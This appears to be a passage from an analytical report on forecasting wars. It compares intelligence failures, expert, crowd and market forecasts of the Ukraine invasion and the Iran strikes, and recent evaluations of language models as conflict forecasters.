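The estimated probability that the next build-up will lead to war falls from 50% at the start to 20% after three build-ups without war and 10% after eight. It is a mistake to keep applying the lower figure when the next build-up looks different from the earlier ones.

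A false alarm can also change whom people trust. In the spring of 1973, Egypt appeared to be preparing for war, and Israel's chief of staff took expensive precautions, although the head of military intelligence thought an attack unlikely. No war came that spring, so the intelligence chief had gained credibility by the time Egypt attacked in October. At Pearl Harbor, an American destroyer reported attacking a submarine more than an hour before the bombing, but the fleet's commander waited for confirmation because he had received doubtful submarine reports before.

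### Whether such failures can be avoided

Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian, argued in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) that the signals of the attack had been buried in "noise", meaning irrelevant or misleading information. The reports that predicted the attack are easy to pick out in hindsight, but officials in 1941 read them alongside many others that pointed to Southeast Asia, the Soviet Union or nothing. She concluded that no amount of intelligence would bring certainty and that governments should design defences that can survive a surprise attack.

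Wohlstetter's explanation fits Cuba better than Gaza. Kent's analysts had a handful of useful reports among more than a thousand, and most of the useful ones came too late. Israeli officers in 2023 had the attack plan and evidence that Hamas was practising it. An expert committee led by a retired general, Sami Turgeman, found that a lack of information did not cause the surprise. According to Israel National News, the committee believed that a professional analysis of the available intelligence could have led to an alert.

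The political scientist Richard Betts made the most pessimistic argument in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), whose subtitle calls intelligence failures inevitable. He thought every reform creates a new problem. If analysts report the worst case each time, leaders stop listening, which was also Kent's objection. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate to argue against the majority, colleagues get used to the routine and ignore it. Reforms also fade as the last disaster recedes. Betts found that leaders usually get some warning but hesitate to act on it, as they did in 1990.

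Later events support his view that reforms decay. After the Agranat Commission criticised Israel's reliance on a single body for intelligence assessments, Israel strengthened its other agencies and created a devil's advocate unit within military intelligence. Yet Hanauer and Connell found that by 2023 the other two main agencies provided little analysis of threats from Gaza, and that officials had few effective ways to challenge established assumptions. In the United States, the director of national intelligence abolished Allen's old post in 2011, arguing that warning was every analyst's job.

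Hanauer and Connell think Israel could probably have prevented or contained the attack if officials had properly analysed, shared and acted on the information they already had. This is compatible with Betts's argument, because a particular failure may be avoidable even if no government can avoid every failure.

Jervis took a position between the two in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), a study of the Iranian revolution and the false belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. He argued that better analysis would often have made analysts less certain without changing their main conclusion. Kent similarly said that the reports on Cuba that arrived after 19 September would have justified softening "highly unlikely", but not predicting missiles.

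A change of that kind can still determine whether to mobilise. If mobilising costs a fiftieth of the damage it would prevent, it is worthwhile at any risk above 2%. An analyst who raises their estimate of the risk from 1% to 15% still expects peace but should now recommend calling up the reserves. The Agranat Commission similarly found that Israel's chief of staff should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the beginning of the week before the war, and a large one by the morning of 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

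## Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026: rival forecasts compared

Analysts' expectations before a surprise attack usually become public years later, through an inquiry or declassified files. But before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, scholars, volunteer forecasters and traders published their forecasts as the crisis developed, often with dates and probabilities. Many did the same before the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026. Both wars therefore allow a comparison between people who asked what a rational government would do and people who gave more weight to troop movements, leaked intelligence or the average opinion of a crowd.

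### Why most experts expected no invasion

By late 2021 Russia had annexed Crimea and spent seven years supporting a war in eastern Ukraine, so the open question was whether it would invade the rest of the country. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) surveyed the most prominent forecasts in English and found that most experts thought a full-scale invasion unlikely. Most of these experts made an expected-utility argument. They expected an invasion to bring a long war, a difficult occupation and, above all, severe economic sanctions. They thought these would weaken Putin at home, so he would choose a less damaging option. Writing for the Institute for the Study of War, for example, Kagan and colleagues reviewed the risks of an invasion and concluded that Putin was very unlikely to launch one.

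The experts were right about the costs of an invasion. Driedger and Polianskii also found that the Russian government had plenty of information suggesting that these costs would be high. In their view, the forecasts were wrong because the experts missed two things about the government.

The first was its acceptance of risk, since an uncertain and possibly ruinous war deters a leader less if that leader likes to gamble. Driedger had found in separate work that Russia took greater risks in its military operations over time, from Georgia in 2008 to Ukraine in 2022. But nobody had measured this trend before 2022, and its highest point is the invasion itself, so it is unclear how visible the trend would have been in advance.

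The second was misplaced certainty: Russian leaders thought the outcome more predictable and the risks smaller than they were. Russia left much of its foreign currency reserves in Western institutions, which froze them as soon as the war began. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said afterward that nobody could have predicted such sanctions. Officials who defected said that subordinates routinely told the leadership what it wanted to hear. Putin's optimism about sanctions also had some basis in experience. Western governments had largely spared Russian oil and gas after 2014, and work on a new gas pipeline to Germany began only a year later.

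Driedger and Polianskii blame thin evidence rather than utility-based reasoning itself. An expected-utility model can include both risk acceptance, which changes how much a leader values a gamble, and misplaced certainty, which changes the probabilities. Before the war, good research on Russia's corrupt elite, its use of covert methods to limit the risks of open war, and its government's concern with survival suggested caution, while the signs of risk acceptance and misplaced certainty were weak. Russian assassinations abroad, for instance, might have shown a taste for risk, or just a calculation that the West would do little in response.

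They also argue that the more successful forecasters considered several causes and stated their assumptions. The political scientist Henry Hale, for example, thought Putin might not invade, but only if he understood the likely reaction at home. This is good practice, but the survey gives no probabilities for these forecasts. A cautious "probably not" always looks better after a war than a confident "no", but the confident experts would have looked better if Russia had withdrawn its troops.

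The survey was not a systematic sample, and opinion elsewhere was more divided. At the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, André Härtel wrote in late November 2021 that the build-up was more than sabre-rattling. In mid-December his colleague Dumitru Minzarari still called the risk of a large-scale invasion very small, because he thought Russia was not ready to break completely with the West.

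### Intelligence, scholars and crowds

The most successful early warnings came from the American and British governments. On 3 December 2021 the Washington Post reported that, according to American intelligence, Russia was planning an offensive with 175,000 troops. In January Britain accused Russia of planning to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv, and on 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade. Neither government published a probability, so nobody can score these warnings against the other forecasts.

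The same governments were much less accurate about how the war would go. O'Brien's report on the failure, *The Russia-Ukraine War*, finds that Western experts grossly overestimated the Russian army and expected a quick, decisive victory. Driedger and Polianskii say the same of senior American officials. This mistake may have helped them predict the invasion, since an easy victory would give Russia more reason to attack. Experts who expected the war to do Russia enormous damage predicted its consequences more accurately but its outbreak less accurately.

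Academic opinion was closer to the intelligence than the published commentary suggests. Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022), in *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, asked international relations scholars at American universities whether Russia would use force in the next year against Ukrainian forces or in parts of Ukraine where it was not already operating. Of the 378 who answered between 16 December and 31 January, 56% said yes, 20% said no and 24% did not know. Other participants answered a similar question about China and Taiwan, and only 11% of them expected an attack, so the scholars as a group distinguished the crisis that led to war from the one that did not.

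They had done far worse eight years earlier. In *TRIP Snap Poll I*, Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues (2014) asked them whether Russian forces would intervene in Ukraine. The poll closed on 27 February 2014, just as Russia was taking over Crimea. Only 14% said yes, while 57% said no and 29% did not know. American intelligence probably explains much of the difference between the two polls. During the 2014 poll, American officials told reporters they saw no sign of an attack, whereas newspapers had printed a leaked invasion plan two weeks before the later poll opened.

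A political scientist writing at Good Authority looked at who had answered correctly in 2014. Scholars at the 25 top-ranked institutions did worst, as did those who identified with the liberal school of international relations, which emphasises law and institutions. Those who belonged to no school did slightly better than the rest, which fits Tetlock's finding that experts with one big idea make worse forecasts. But the political scientist warned that conspiracy theorists who see military intervention behind every crisis would also have done well on this question.

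Neither poll gives a probability of war. The 56% is the share of scholars who thought new fighting more likely than not. If all 378 had put the chance at 60%, all of them would have answered yes. Treated as a probability, the 56% would have a Brier score of 0.19. Leaving out those who did not know raises the share to 74% and improves the score to 0.07 without any change in the scholars' opinions.

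The wording of the scholars' poll also made it easier to be right. A blogger argued in Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* that a small additional operation would have been enough for a "yes". RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) required at least 50,000 uniformed Russian troops to enter the country. A forecaster who saw a 60% chance of some new use of force, and thought one in three such cases would be a full invasion, could consistently answer "yes" to the scholars' poll and 20% to RAND's question.

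The forecasting website Metaculus asked its users for the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022, and its *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) lists how their forecast rose. The real-money market Insight Prediction stood at 78% on the eve of the invasion, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022). For comparison, the last row of the table shows the share of international crises since 1945 that have become full-scale wars.

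| Forecast | Date | Probability of invasion | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 12 December | 35% | 0.42 |
| Metaculus | 18 January | 52% | 0.23 |
| Metaculus | 12 February | 65% | 0.12 |
| Metaculus | 19 February | 75% | 0.06 |
| Metaculus | 22 February | 89% | 0.01 |
| Insight Prediction | Eve of invasion | 78% | 0.05 |
| Base rate for crises | Any | 17% | 0.69 |

The final scores are excellent, but a tournament would average the scores over the whole period. If the Metaculus forecast rose in straight lines between the listed dates, its average score over the 74 days before the invasion was about 0.23, barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. The crowd was most accurate in the last few days, when governments had the least time to use the forecast. Its 35% forecast in December was still far more useful than an expert's assurance that Putin would not invade, because a 35%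 risk justifies a lot of preparation.

The RAND crowd's final forecast was 88.5%, but its question closed on 28 February, four days after the invasion began, so that figure doesn't belong in the table.

Insight Prediction's founder, Douglas Campbell, apologised for his market's low price. One wealthy trader had bought most of the "no" shares, which was enough to hold the price down on a new site with few users. Anyone who trusted Metaculus's 89% forecast could have bought "yes" shares at 78 cents for an expected profit of 14%, but too few people did, including Campbell. The gap between the sites was sometimes wider. In March, after the invasion, Insight Prediction's price implied a 52% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv, while Metaculus's forecast on almost the same question was 92%.

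### From a base rate to a forecast of invasion

The likelihood ratios below are assumptions, chosen to show how a forecaster could have moved from a base rate to a figure like 75% or 80%.

Suppose the forecaster starts in the autumn of 2021 with a 2% chance of a full-scale invasion within a year. That is hundreds of times the rate for an average pair of states, but Russia and Ukraine were already in conflict over territory. By early December American intelligence had counted 70,000 Russian troops near the border, and Ukraine had counted more than 90,000. The build-up of the previous spring had been at least as large and had not led to an invasion, so this one deserves only a moderate likelihood ratio, say 10. The odds go from 1:49 to 10:49, which is a probability of 17%. This happens to match the base rate for crises since 1945. (A forecaster who started from that rate and then multiplied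 by 10 would probably be counting the troops twice.)

The leaked invasion plan then raises the probability to 45%, if such a leak is four times as likely when a government means to attack as when it is bluffing. In January and February the force kept growing, and Russia made demands that NATO was almost certain to reject. If these developments were five times as likely before an invasion, even after accounting for the leaked plan, the probability rises to 80%.

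Many experts in effect added one more piece of evidence, that the war would be ruinous for Russia. If they considered such high costs 20 times as common in crises that end peacefully as in crises that end in war, the forecast would fall from 80% back to 17%. If they considered them only twice as common, it would fall to 67%. The smaller adjustment is more realistic because many past wars were also very costly for the states that started them, so the base rate already reflects part of the deterrent effect.

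| Starting probability | Ignoring the leaked plan | Using all the evidence | Also treating costs as strong evidence of peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| 2% | 51% | 80% | 17% |
| 5% | 72% | 91% | 34% |

Reasonable people could have reached almost any result in this table. The results depend heavily on the starting probability and on trust in American intelligence, which many Europeans doubted after its errors about Iraqi weapons in 2003. They depend most on how strongly a forecaster expects the prospect of losses to deter an attack. An expert who gave those losses enough weight could have accepted every report about troops and still expected peace.

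The real forecasts on Metaculus rose in similarly modest steps. The odds rose 15-fold between 12 December and 22 February, but the rise from 52% to 65%, for example, needs a likelihood ratio of only 1.7.

### Was the invasion rational?

Mark Cancian, a military analyst, argues in CSIS's *Putin’s Invasion Was Immoral but Not Irrational* that Putin took a reasonable gamble and lost. He lists five Russian assumptions that turned out to be false but had support before the war.

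- Ukraine was divided, and 40% of its people told pollsters they would not defend the country.
- President Zelensky was a former comedian with an approval rating of about 31%.
- The Russian army had reformed since 2008 and had performed well in Crimea and Syria.
- The Ukrainian army had obsolete equipment and relied on conscripts.
- American efforts to train and arm forces in Syria and Afghanistan had failed, so Western weapons would probably arrive slowly.

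The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato also defend the decision as rational in *How States Think* (2023). They call a policy rational if it rests on a credible theory and follows real deliberation, whether or not it succeeds. They think Putin's decision meets this standard because he acted on a familiar balance-of-power theory and wanted to stop Ukraine from becoming a Western stronghold on Russia's border.

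Critics reply that this standard is too easy to meet, and that Putin may not have met even that. Driedger and Polianskii cite Western security officials who found that prominent Russian advisers were startled to hear what Putin had been telling foreign governments. Their surprise is hard to reconcile with serious deliberation. The two sides also mean different things by "rational". Someone can act sensibly on bad information, but a government that punishes honest reporting is partly responsible for being misinformed.

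For a forecaster, it matters more whether a rational actor model could have predicted the invasion beforehand. Suppose that a quick victory was worth 100 to Putin, a long war −150 and not attacking 0. If p is his estimate of the chance of a quick victory, attacking is worth

100p − 150(1 − p) = 250p − 150,

which is positive if p is above 60%. A Putin who believed his generals and put p at 80% would attack, and one who put it at 30% would not. After the invasion, an analyst can infer that p must have been high and call the decision rational. If Putin had stayed at home, the same analyst could have inferred that p was low and called that rational too.

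Mearsheimer argued in a 2014 *Foreign Affairs* article that Putin surely understood that trying to subdue Ukraine would be like swallowing a porcupine. The article already gave Mearsheimer's explanation of why Russia felt threatened by NATO, but at the time he saw the costs of conquest as a reason against it.

The model can still produce a forecast if the analyst assigns a probability to each input in advance. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Putin's p was above 60% would have forecast a 50% chance of invasion. Cancian's five points were public before the war and could have informed that estimate, but they might not have changed many minds, because most concern the fighting. The experts in Driedger and Polianskii's survey did not expect Ukraine to stop the Russian army outside Kyiv either. They mostly expected sanctions and a long occupation to deter Putin, and Cancian's list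 does not include sanctions. To forecast the invasion from Putin's interests, the experts would have had to guess that he expected weak sanctions or did not mind strong ones.

### Iran in June 2025

Iran was a different kind of case for forecasters because it involved two attackers whose intentions people discussed openly for months. On 13 June 2025 Israel began air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and military leadership. On 21 June the United States joined in and bombed the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan (Stanford CISAC, *The US Strike on Iran’s Nuclear Sites*).

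Most crowds had considered an Israeli attack quite possible, but their confidence fell as it approached. On Manifold, a play-money market, *Will Israel strike Iran's nuclear facilities before the end of 2025?* stood at 63% in early April, 50% on 19 April and 36% on 19 May, less than four weeks before the attack. The price should fall as the deadline approaches, but at a constant daily risk it would have fallen only to 56% by 19 May. The rest of the fall probably reflects the nuclear talks that the United States and Iran began in April, which made a deal seem more likely. Israel attacked while the talks were still going on.

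Good Judgment Open is a public site that grew out of Tetlock's tournament team. The 45 forecasters on its question *Will the Israeli Defense Forces (IDF) attempt to execute a military strike* (2025) gave a strike before 1 November a final probability of 54%. The question closed at about the time of the first explosions. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Iran be at war with another country in the next year?* was less accurate. Its final forecast was only 29%, and its Brier score was 0.50, compared with 0.21 for the Good Judgment crowd.

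The forecasts of an American strike on Iran show why the timing of a "final" forecast matters. In Good Judgment Open's *Will the US' national military forces attempt to execute a military strike* (2025), 125 forecasters ended at 38%, a Brier score of 0.38. The question closed at 23:30 UTC on 21 June, after the first bombs fell but before President Trump announced them. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States launch a kinetic strike against Iran* (2025) finished at 92%, which would score 0.006. The gap may not reflect better forecasting, because RAND did not resolve its question until 23 June, two days after the strike, and some of its forecasters may have entered their final numbers after watching the news. The RAND question also opened on 18 June, when Israel was already at war and reporters were writing that Trump might join. The 92% is therefore weak evidence of the crowd's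 ability to foresee the strike.

### The attack of 28 February 2026

After the war of June 2025, Iran and the United States returned to talks. In January 2026 the Iranian government killed thousands of protesters, and Trump told protesters that help was on its way. Talks in Muscat and Geneva followed while American forces gathered in the region. The last round ended on 26 February without a deal. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran's military and nuclear infrastructure and, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report* (2026), killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

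This time the crowds expected an attack. MNI's *Probability Of US Strike On Iran Spikes Amid Surge Of Military Assets* reported that on 18 February Polymarket traders gave a 60% chance of an American strike by the end of March and 75% by the end of the year. By 21 February, forecasters on Good Judgment Open's 2026 version of its question also gave 75% for the whole year, up about 13 points in a month. On 23 February, Manifold's *What will happen relating to Iran before April 1, 2026?* had American air strikes at 66% but the removal of Khamenei at only 20%. All of these figures predate the attack.

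The traders knew much less about when the strikes would begin. On 23 February they put the chance of a strike at 2% for that day and 13% by the 27th, according to bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026). Persian Popoff's *US Strikes Iran By...?* (2026), an anonymous website that tracked the market, recorded these prices on 25 February, three days before the attack.

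| Strike by | Price on 25 February | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 10% | 0.81 |
| 15 March | 47% | 0.28 |
| 31 March | 61% | 0.15 |
| 30 June | 69% | 0.10 |

The prices are consistent with each other, although the first row could be quoted alone to discredit the market and the last to praise it. If the daily risk was constant, a 61% chance of a strike by 31 March implies a chance of about 8% by 28 February. The traders thought a strike was likely within weeks and treated the date as close to random.

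Market prices from the final hours before the war are a less reliable measure of public foresight. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) found that between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC on 28 February, traders bet large sums on an imminent attack. The strikes began at 06:15. The buyers may have had inside information, so the last price before the attack may reflect a leak rather than the foresight of ordinary traders.

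### What the forecasters of the Iran war relied on

In the weeks before the attack, forecasters reasoned mostly about troops and negotiations. ACAPS's *Anticipating Possible US Strikes on Iran* (2026) noted on 10 February that the United States was moving more forces into the region than it had before the June 2025 war. Metaculus users answering *Will the United States attack Iran before April 2026?* listed the build-up and the weakness of the Iranian government as reasons to expect a strike. They listed Iran's stated interest in peace and the refusal of regional powers to let American planes use their airspace as reasons to doubt one. The build-up could also have been meant to pressure Iran in the talks. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering Storm* (2026) cites Western intelligence sources who thought it went far beyond what deterrence required.

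Charles Allen had made a similar argument about the Iraqi force near Kuwait in 1990. The case for expecting war in Iran was easier to make, because the same two governments had attacked it eight months earlier. Under UCDP's rules, the 2026 fighting between Israel and Iran did not count as a new onset because the gap was too short. The relevant base rate was how often a recent war resumes, which is much higher than the rate for new wars.

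Trump's attitude to risk also seems to have changed. Madhani and Boak (2026) wrote in *A month before Iran strikes, Trump told Iranian protesters help was on the way* that the attack showed a "dramatic evolution in risk tolerance". Driedger and Polianskii found something similar about Putin, but experts on Russia had much less evidence of the change in advance than forecasters had about Trump. By February 2026 Trump had already bombed Iran once and sent troops to seize the president of Venezuela, so an analyst who still assumed that he would avoid risky operations would have been ignoring recent events.

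Some individuals were more confident than the markets. A former American intelligence official who informally advised the Trump administration told Scahill and Hussain (2026), reporters at Drop Site News, that strikes within weeks were 80–90% likely. He based this partly on private information from conversations with serving officials. The foreign policy analyst Trita Parsi wrote on 14 January that many signs pointed to imminent war. Quotient, a small company that scores experts' public predictions, rated Parsi highly because he kept predicting a strike while the market price fell to about 17.5 cents on 24 February.

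That price must have been for an early deadline, since traders at the time put the chance of a strike by the end of March at about 60%. Prices for early deadlines fall as the days run out, even if traders still expect a war later. So part of the apparent disagreement between Parsi and the market could have been about timing. More than six weeks before the war began, Parsi wrote that it was "imminent", so he may have been further off on timing than the traders were.

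The political scientist Robert Pape made the boldest forecast. In *Eight for Eight* (Pape, 2026), he recalls arguing in June 2025 that if the United States bombed Fordow, it would be drawn into bombing aimed at regime change within about a year, which happened after eight months. He based the forecast on a theory that a great power's first strike fails to settle the dispute and gives the target new reasons to resist, so the attacker escalates to regain control. After bombing Fordow, the United States could not confirm that Iran's enriched uranium was gone, and the fear of what had survived made a larger attack look necessary.

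The forecast was specific and correct, and Pape says he made it months before the crowds were discussing a second American attack. His claim to have been right about eight turns of the war in a row deserves less weight, because he chose and scored the predictions himself and gave no probabilities for them. In several, he predicted that American pressure would fail to make Iran give in, which was already likely given the record of past air campaigns and blockades. Still, Pape used the theory to explain why a limited strike would lead to a larger one, and a forecaster could not get that explanation from counting troops. He could test the theory more convincingly by stating probabilities for future crises, including some in which he expects no escalation.

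### How an alarmist would have scored

We can't tell from two wars alone whether a forecaster has real insight or always predicts war. A forecaster who said 75% in every crisis would have had a Brier score of 0.06 on both wars (lower is better), while one who always gave the base rate of 17% would have scored 0.69. But across 100 crises of which 17 become wars, the first forecaster would average 0.48 and the second 0.14.

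The crowds look better on the few comparable questions about events that did not happen. Before Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Good Judgment Open asked whether Israel would strike by 1 May. Its forecasters finished at 3%, and no strike came by that date. That was an easy forecast in the last days before the deadline, but it shows that they did not give high probabilities to every question about Iran.

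Two cases are enough to reject a strong claim, but not to choose between more moderate ones. An expert who gave the invasion of Ukraine a 1% chance because of its costs, when Metaculus users gave it 50% in January, made a bad forecast that bad luck cannot plausibly excuse. But if one forecaster had given both wars a 60% chance and another had given both 40%, the two outcomes together would favour the first by only 2.25 to 1.

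## Language models as forecasters of war

An AI system can answer thousands of forecasting questions a year, so it should be possible to distinguish its skill from luck much sooner than a person's. Most of the systems now competing use language models, which are trained on text and can answer questions and give probability estimates. The best systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on general questions. Much less is known about how well these systems forecast war, because few of the questions concern it.

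### Level with skilled humans on general questions

Metaculus runs the most direct comparison of language models with human forecasters. Developers enter bots that collect news on a question, pass it to one or more language models and submit a forecast. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and the bots cannot see their answers. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots, chosen by their scores on other questions, and compares the result with the humans' combined forecast. A lead of one point means giving roughly 1% more probability to what happened (50.5% rather than 50%, for example). In the newest results, published on 1 December, the two teams scored almost the same (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

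| Tournament | Bots' average score against the humans |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to show that the humans were better (p = 0.935). Judging from that p-value, the margin of error is about six points either way, so one team could still have a modest advantage that the tournament was too short to detect. The best individual humans remain slightly ahead. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

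ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, has produced similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

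Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with an old score. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has a financial interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its statistical adjustment for the time gap gets less reliable as the gap grows. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

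On market questions, ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price, and an entrant can score well by repeating it. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous critic, looked at all 527 forecasters tested by 11 August in *The Copier Line* and found none that clearly beat the price it was given. The superforecasters didn't either, so this doesn't show that humans are better. But a good score on these questions may reflect the traders' judgement. A system that copies the market price of a war gives a government no information it couldn't already look up.

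Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. This seems right for the best specialised systems, though slightly overstated if they are compared with the best individuals in Wilson's results. Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised ones.

### How much of this concerns war

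Typical questions in the spring tournament asked how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares. Geopolitics and nuclear risk were two of 17 categories, and Metaculus gives no separate score for either. Humans and bots compete together in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI system finished third in the spring Cup and that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup by late August. De Neufville works with Preseen, the company whose system came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions a Cup question about an American attack on Iran, but one question out of about fifty can hardly have decided either ranking.

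ForecastBench covers conflict somewhat more. One of the five sources for its automatically generated questions is ACLED, a database of violent events and protests. These questions come from fixed templates applied to regular data, which suits a system that can look up a base rate quickly. They test much the same skill as VIEWS does and are of little use for judging whether a government at peace will attack.

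The bots may also be at a disadvantage in forecasting war because questions about the start of a war are nearly always yes-or-no. In the spring, they did worse than the humans on yes-or-no questions (−2.51 points over 63 questions) and better on questions with numeric answers (+3.47 over 21). Both samples are small, so the difference could be due to chance.

Governments often need conditional forecasts, such as how the risk of war would change if they sent an aircraft carrier or offered a concession. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found the AI systems of the time significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters.

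Even a perfect forecast of how likely war is after a government sends an aircraft carrier can mislead readers about the carrier's effect. Governments send carriers when war already looks likely, so war will be more common after they send one than when they don't, even if each carrier makes war less likely. To isolate the carrier's effect, a forecaster has to compare situations that are otherwise equally dangerous. The institute is studying this problem with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

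### Why tests on past wars mislead

Old war questions don't measure a model's forecasting if its training data includes the outcome, so researchers can't simply use them to get more questions. A model asked in 2026 whether Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022 has been trained on thousands of articles about the invasion, and a correct answer would show only recall. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites research which found that models told to ignore information do not reliably answer as if they lacked it.

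Using a model whose training ended before the event is better, but the answer can still leak in through a web search. News sites update old articles, and a page dated before a war may contain a link or a paragraph added after it. One system, AIA Forecaster, had a Brier score of 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If a system reads 20 results for each question and the leaks are spread evenly, about 28% of questions will have at least one. A few leaked answers could easily produce a lead of 0.003.

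The choice of questions can leak information too. Someone who writes questions about a crisis afterwards tends to ask about the things that became important, and in a crisis that ended in war, those are mostly steps towards war. A model that always predicts escalation will score well on such questions.

### Forecasting by the name of the country

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how language models go wrong on conflict. It tested whether two models could predict, for 22 countries, if deaths in the next 30 days would be more than 30% above their recent level. Nemkova also measured English-language press coverage of each country relative to the number of violent events there. Israel had 63.9 articles per event and Myanmar had 0.29.

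Nemkova gave Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o only the name of the country and the dates, and compared them with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The regression used eleven measures of recent violence, but not the country's identity. The test covered 660 cases that were not in the regression's training data. The scores are F1, where higher is better.

| Press coverage | Cases | Share that escalated | Always "yes" | Llama | GPT-4o | Regression |
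|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 210 | 25% | 0.403 | 0.403 | 0.323 | 0.400 |
| Medium | 330 | 22% | 0.366 | 0.386 | 0.356 | 0.408 |
| Heavy | 120 | 4% | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.370 |
| All | 660 | 20% | 0.333 | 0.374 | 0.333 | 0.402 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from little-covered countries, such as Somalia and South Sudan. GPT-4o never predicted it in the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and missed all five escalations there, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Overall, GPT-4o did no better than a program that always predicts escalation.

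Both models were making a base-rate error by country. They correctly predicted that escalation would be more common in the first group than in the second, but they treated it as certain where the rate was 25% and impossible where the rate was 4%. Even if they had given the correct rates, their forecasts would have been the same for every month in a country, so nobody could have used them to decide when to act.

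The comparison with the regression is less fair than it looks. The regression did better overall because it had data on whether violence was rising, whereas Llama was given only the dates. A forecaster who has only the dates and doesn't remember what happened can't distinguish one month in Somalia from another, and gets the highest possible F1 by always answering "yes". Llama's answers for the little-covered countries were therefore the best available under the scoring rule.

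Nemkova therefore ran a second test that also gave the models the number of violent events in each of three earlier months. Their scores fell to 0.252 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o. Nemkova concludes that the models had the information but could not interpret it. However, the counts left out deaths and ended before the final month of data used in the regression, so the models still had less information than the regression did.

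A companion experiment addresses part of that objection. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave Llama much fuller evidence on 310 cases in five countries, including conflict statistics and the output of other forecasting programs. Deaths rose by the required amount in 21% of cases. Llama's F1 was 0.278, and asking it to reflect on its answer raised this only to 0.297. Nemkova and Indukuri then had Llama identify the kind of uncertainty and apply a matching remedy, such as comparing sources that disagreed or giving more weight to recent reports. This raised the score to 0.379, although the score was 0.338 when the remedy was chosen at random.

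Always answering "yes" would have scored 0.347 on those cases, and only the matched remedies did better. After Nemkova and Indukuri recalibrated Llama's stated confidence, its Brier score was about 0.166 in every version of the test, the same as a constant forecast of 21% would get. The evidence apparently gave this model almost no help in identifying which weeks were dangerous.

Both models date from 2024, when bots were still clearly behind humans on Metaculus, and later models may do much better. The measure concerns rising violence, mostly in countries already at war. Human analysts also make this error when they think of Israel as well defended or Somalia as always violent.

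### The Iran war in eleven snapshots

The attack on Iran by the United States and Israel in February 2026 provided a harder test for newer models. The war began after their training had ended, so they could not have memorised it. Li and colleagues chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and collected news articles published before each one. They gave the articles to five models and asked for probabilities on 42 questions about what would happen next.

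On 27 February, the day before the attack, every model rated an American strike as likely. The percentages below are calculated from the scores that Li and colleagues published.

| Model | US strikes Iran | US puts sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 75% | 65% |

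The models' reasoning was strategic, and better than that of the experts who had expected Putin to avoid a costly war. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the build-up had become "a trap of Trump's own making", because withdrawing such a large force without a deal would damage his credibility. But the figures in the first column are less impressive than they look, because the question had no deadline. They are closer to the 75% that human forecasters gave for the whole year than to the market's low price for a strike by 28 February. The articles also contained other people's forecasts, and one model's notes mention a source who had put the chance of military action at 90%.

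The second column shows that the forecasts were inconsistent. A government that puts diplomacy ahead of force does not usually bomb the other side, yet for every model the two probabilities add up to at least 126%. The word "could" may explain some of this. When Li and colleagues asked an open question before the strikes about how the conflict would end, all the models described a fairly quick diplomatic settlement and described the build-up mainly as pressure, even though they gave war a probability of at least 75%.

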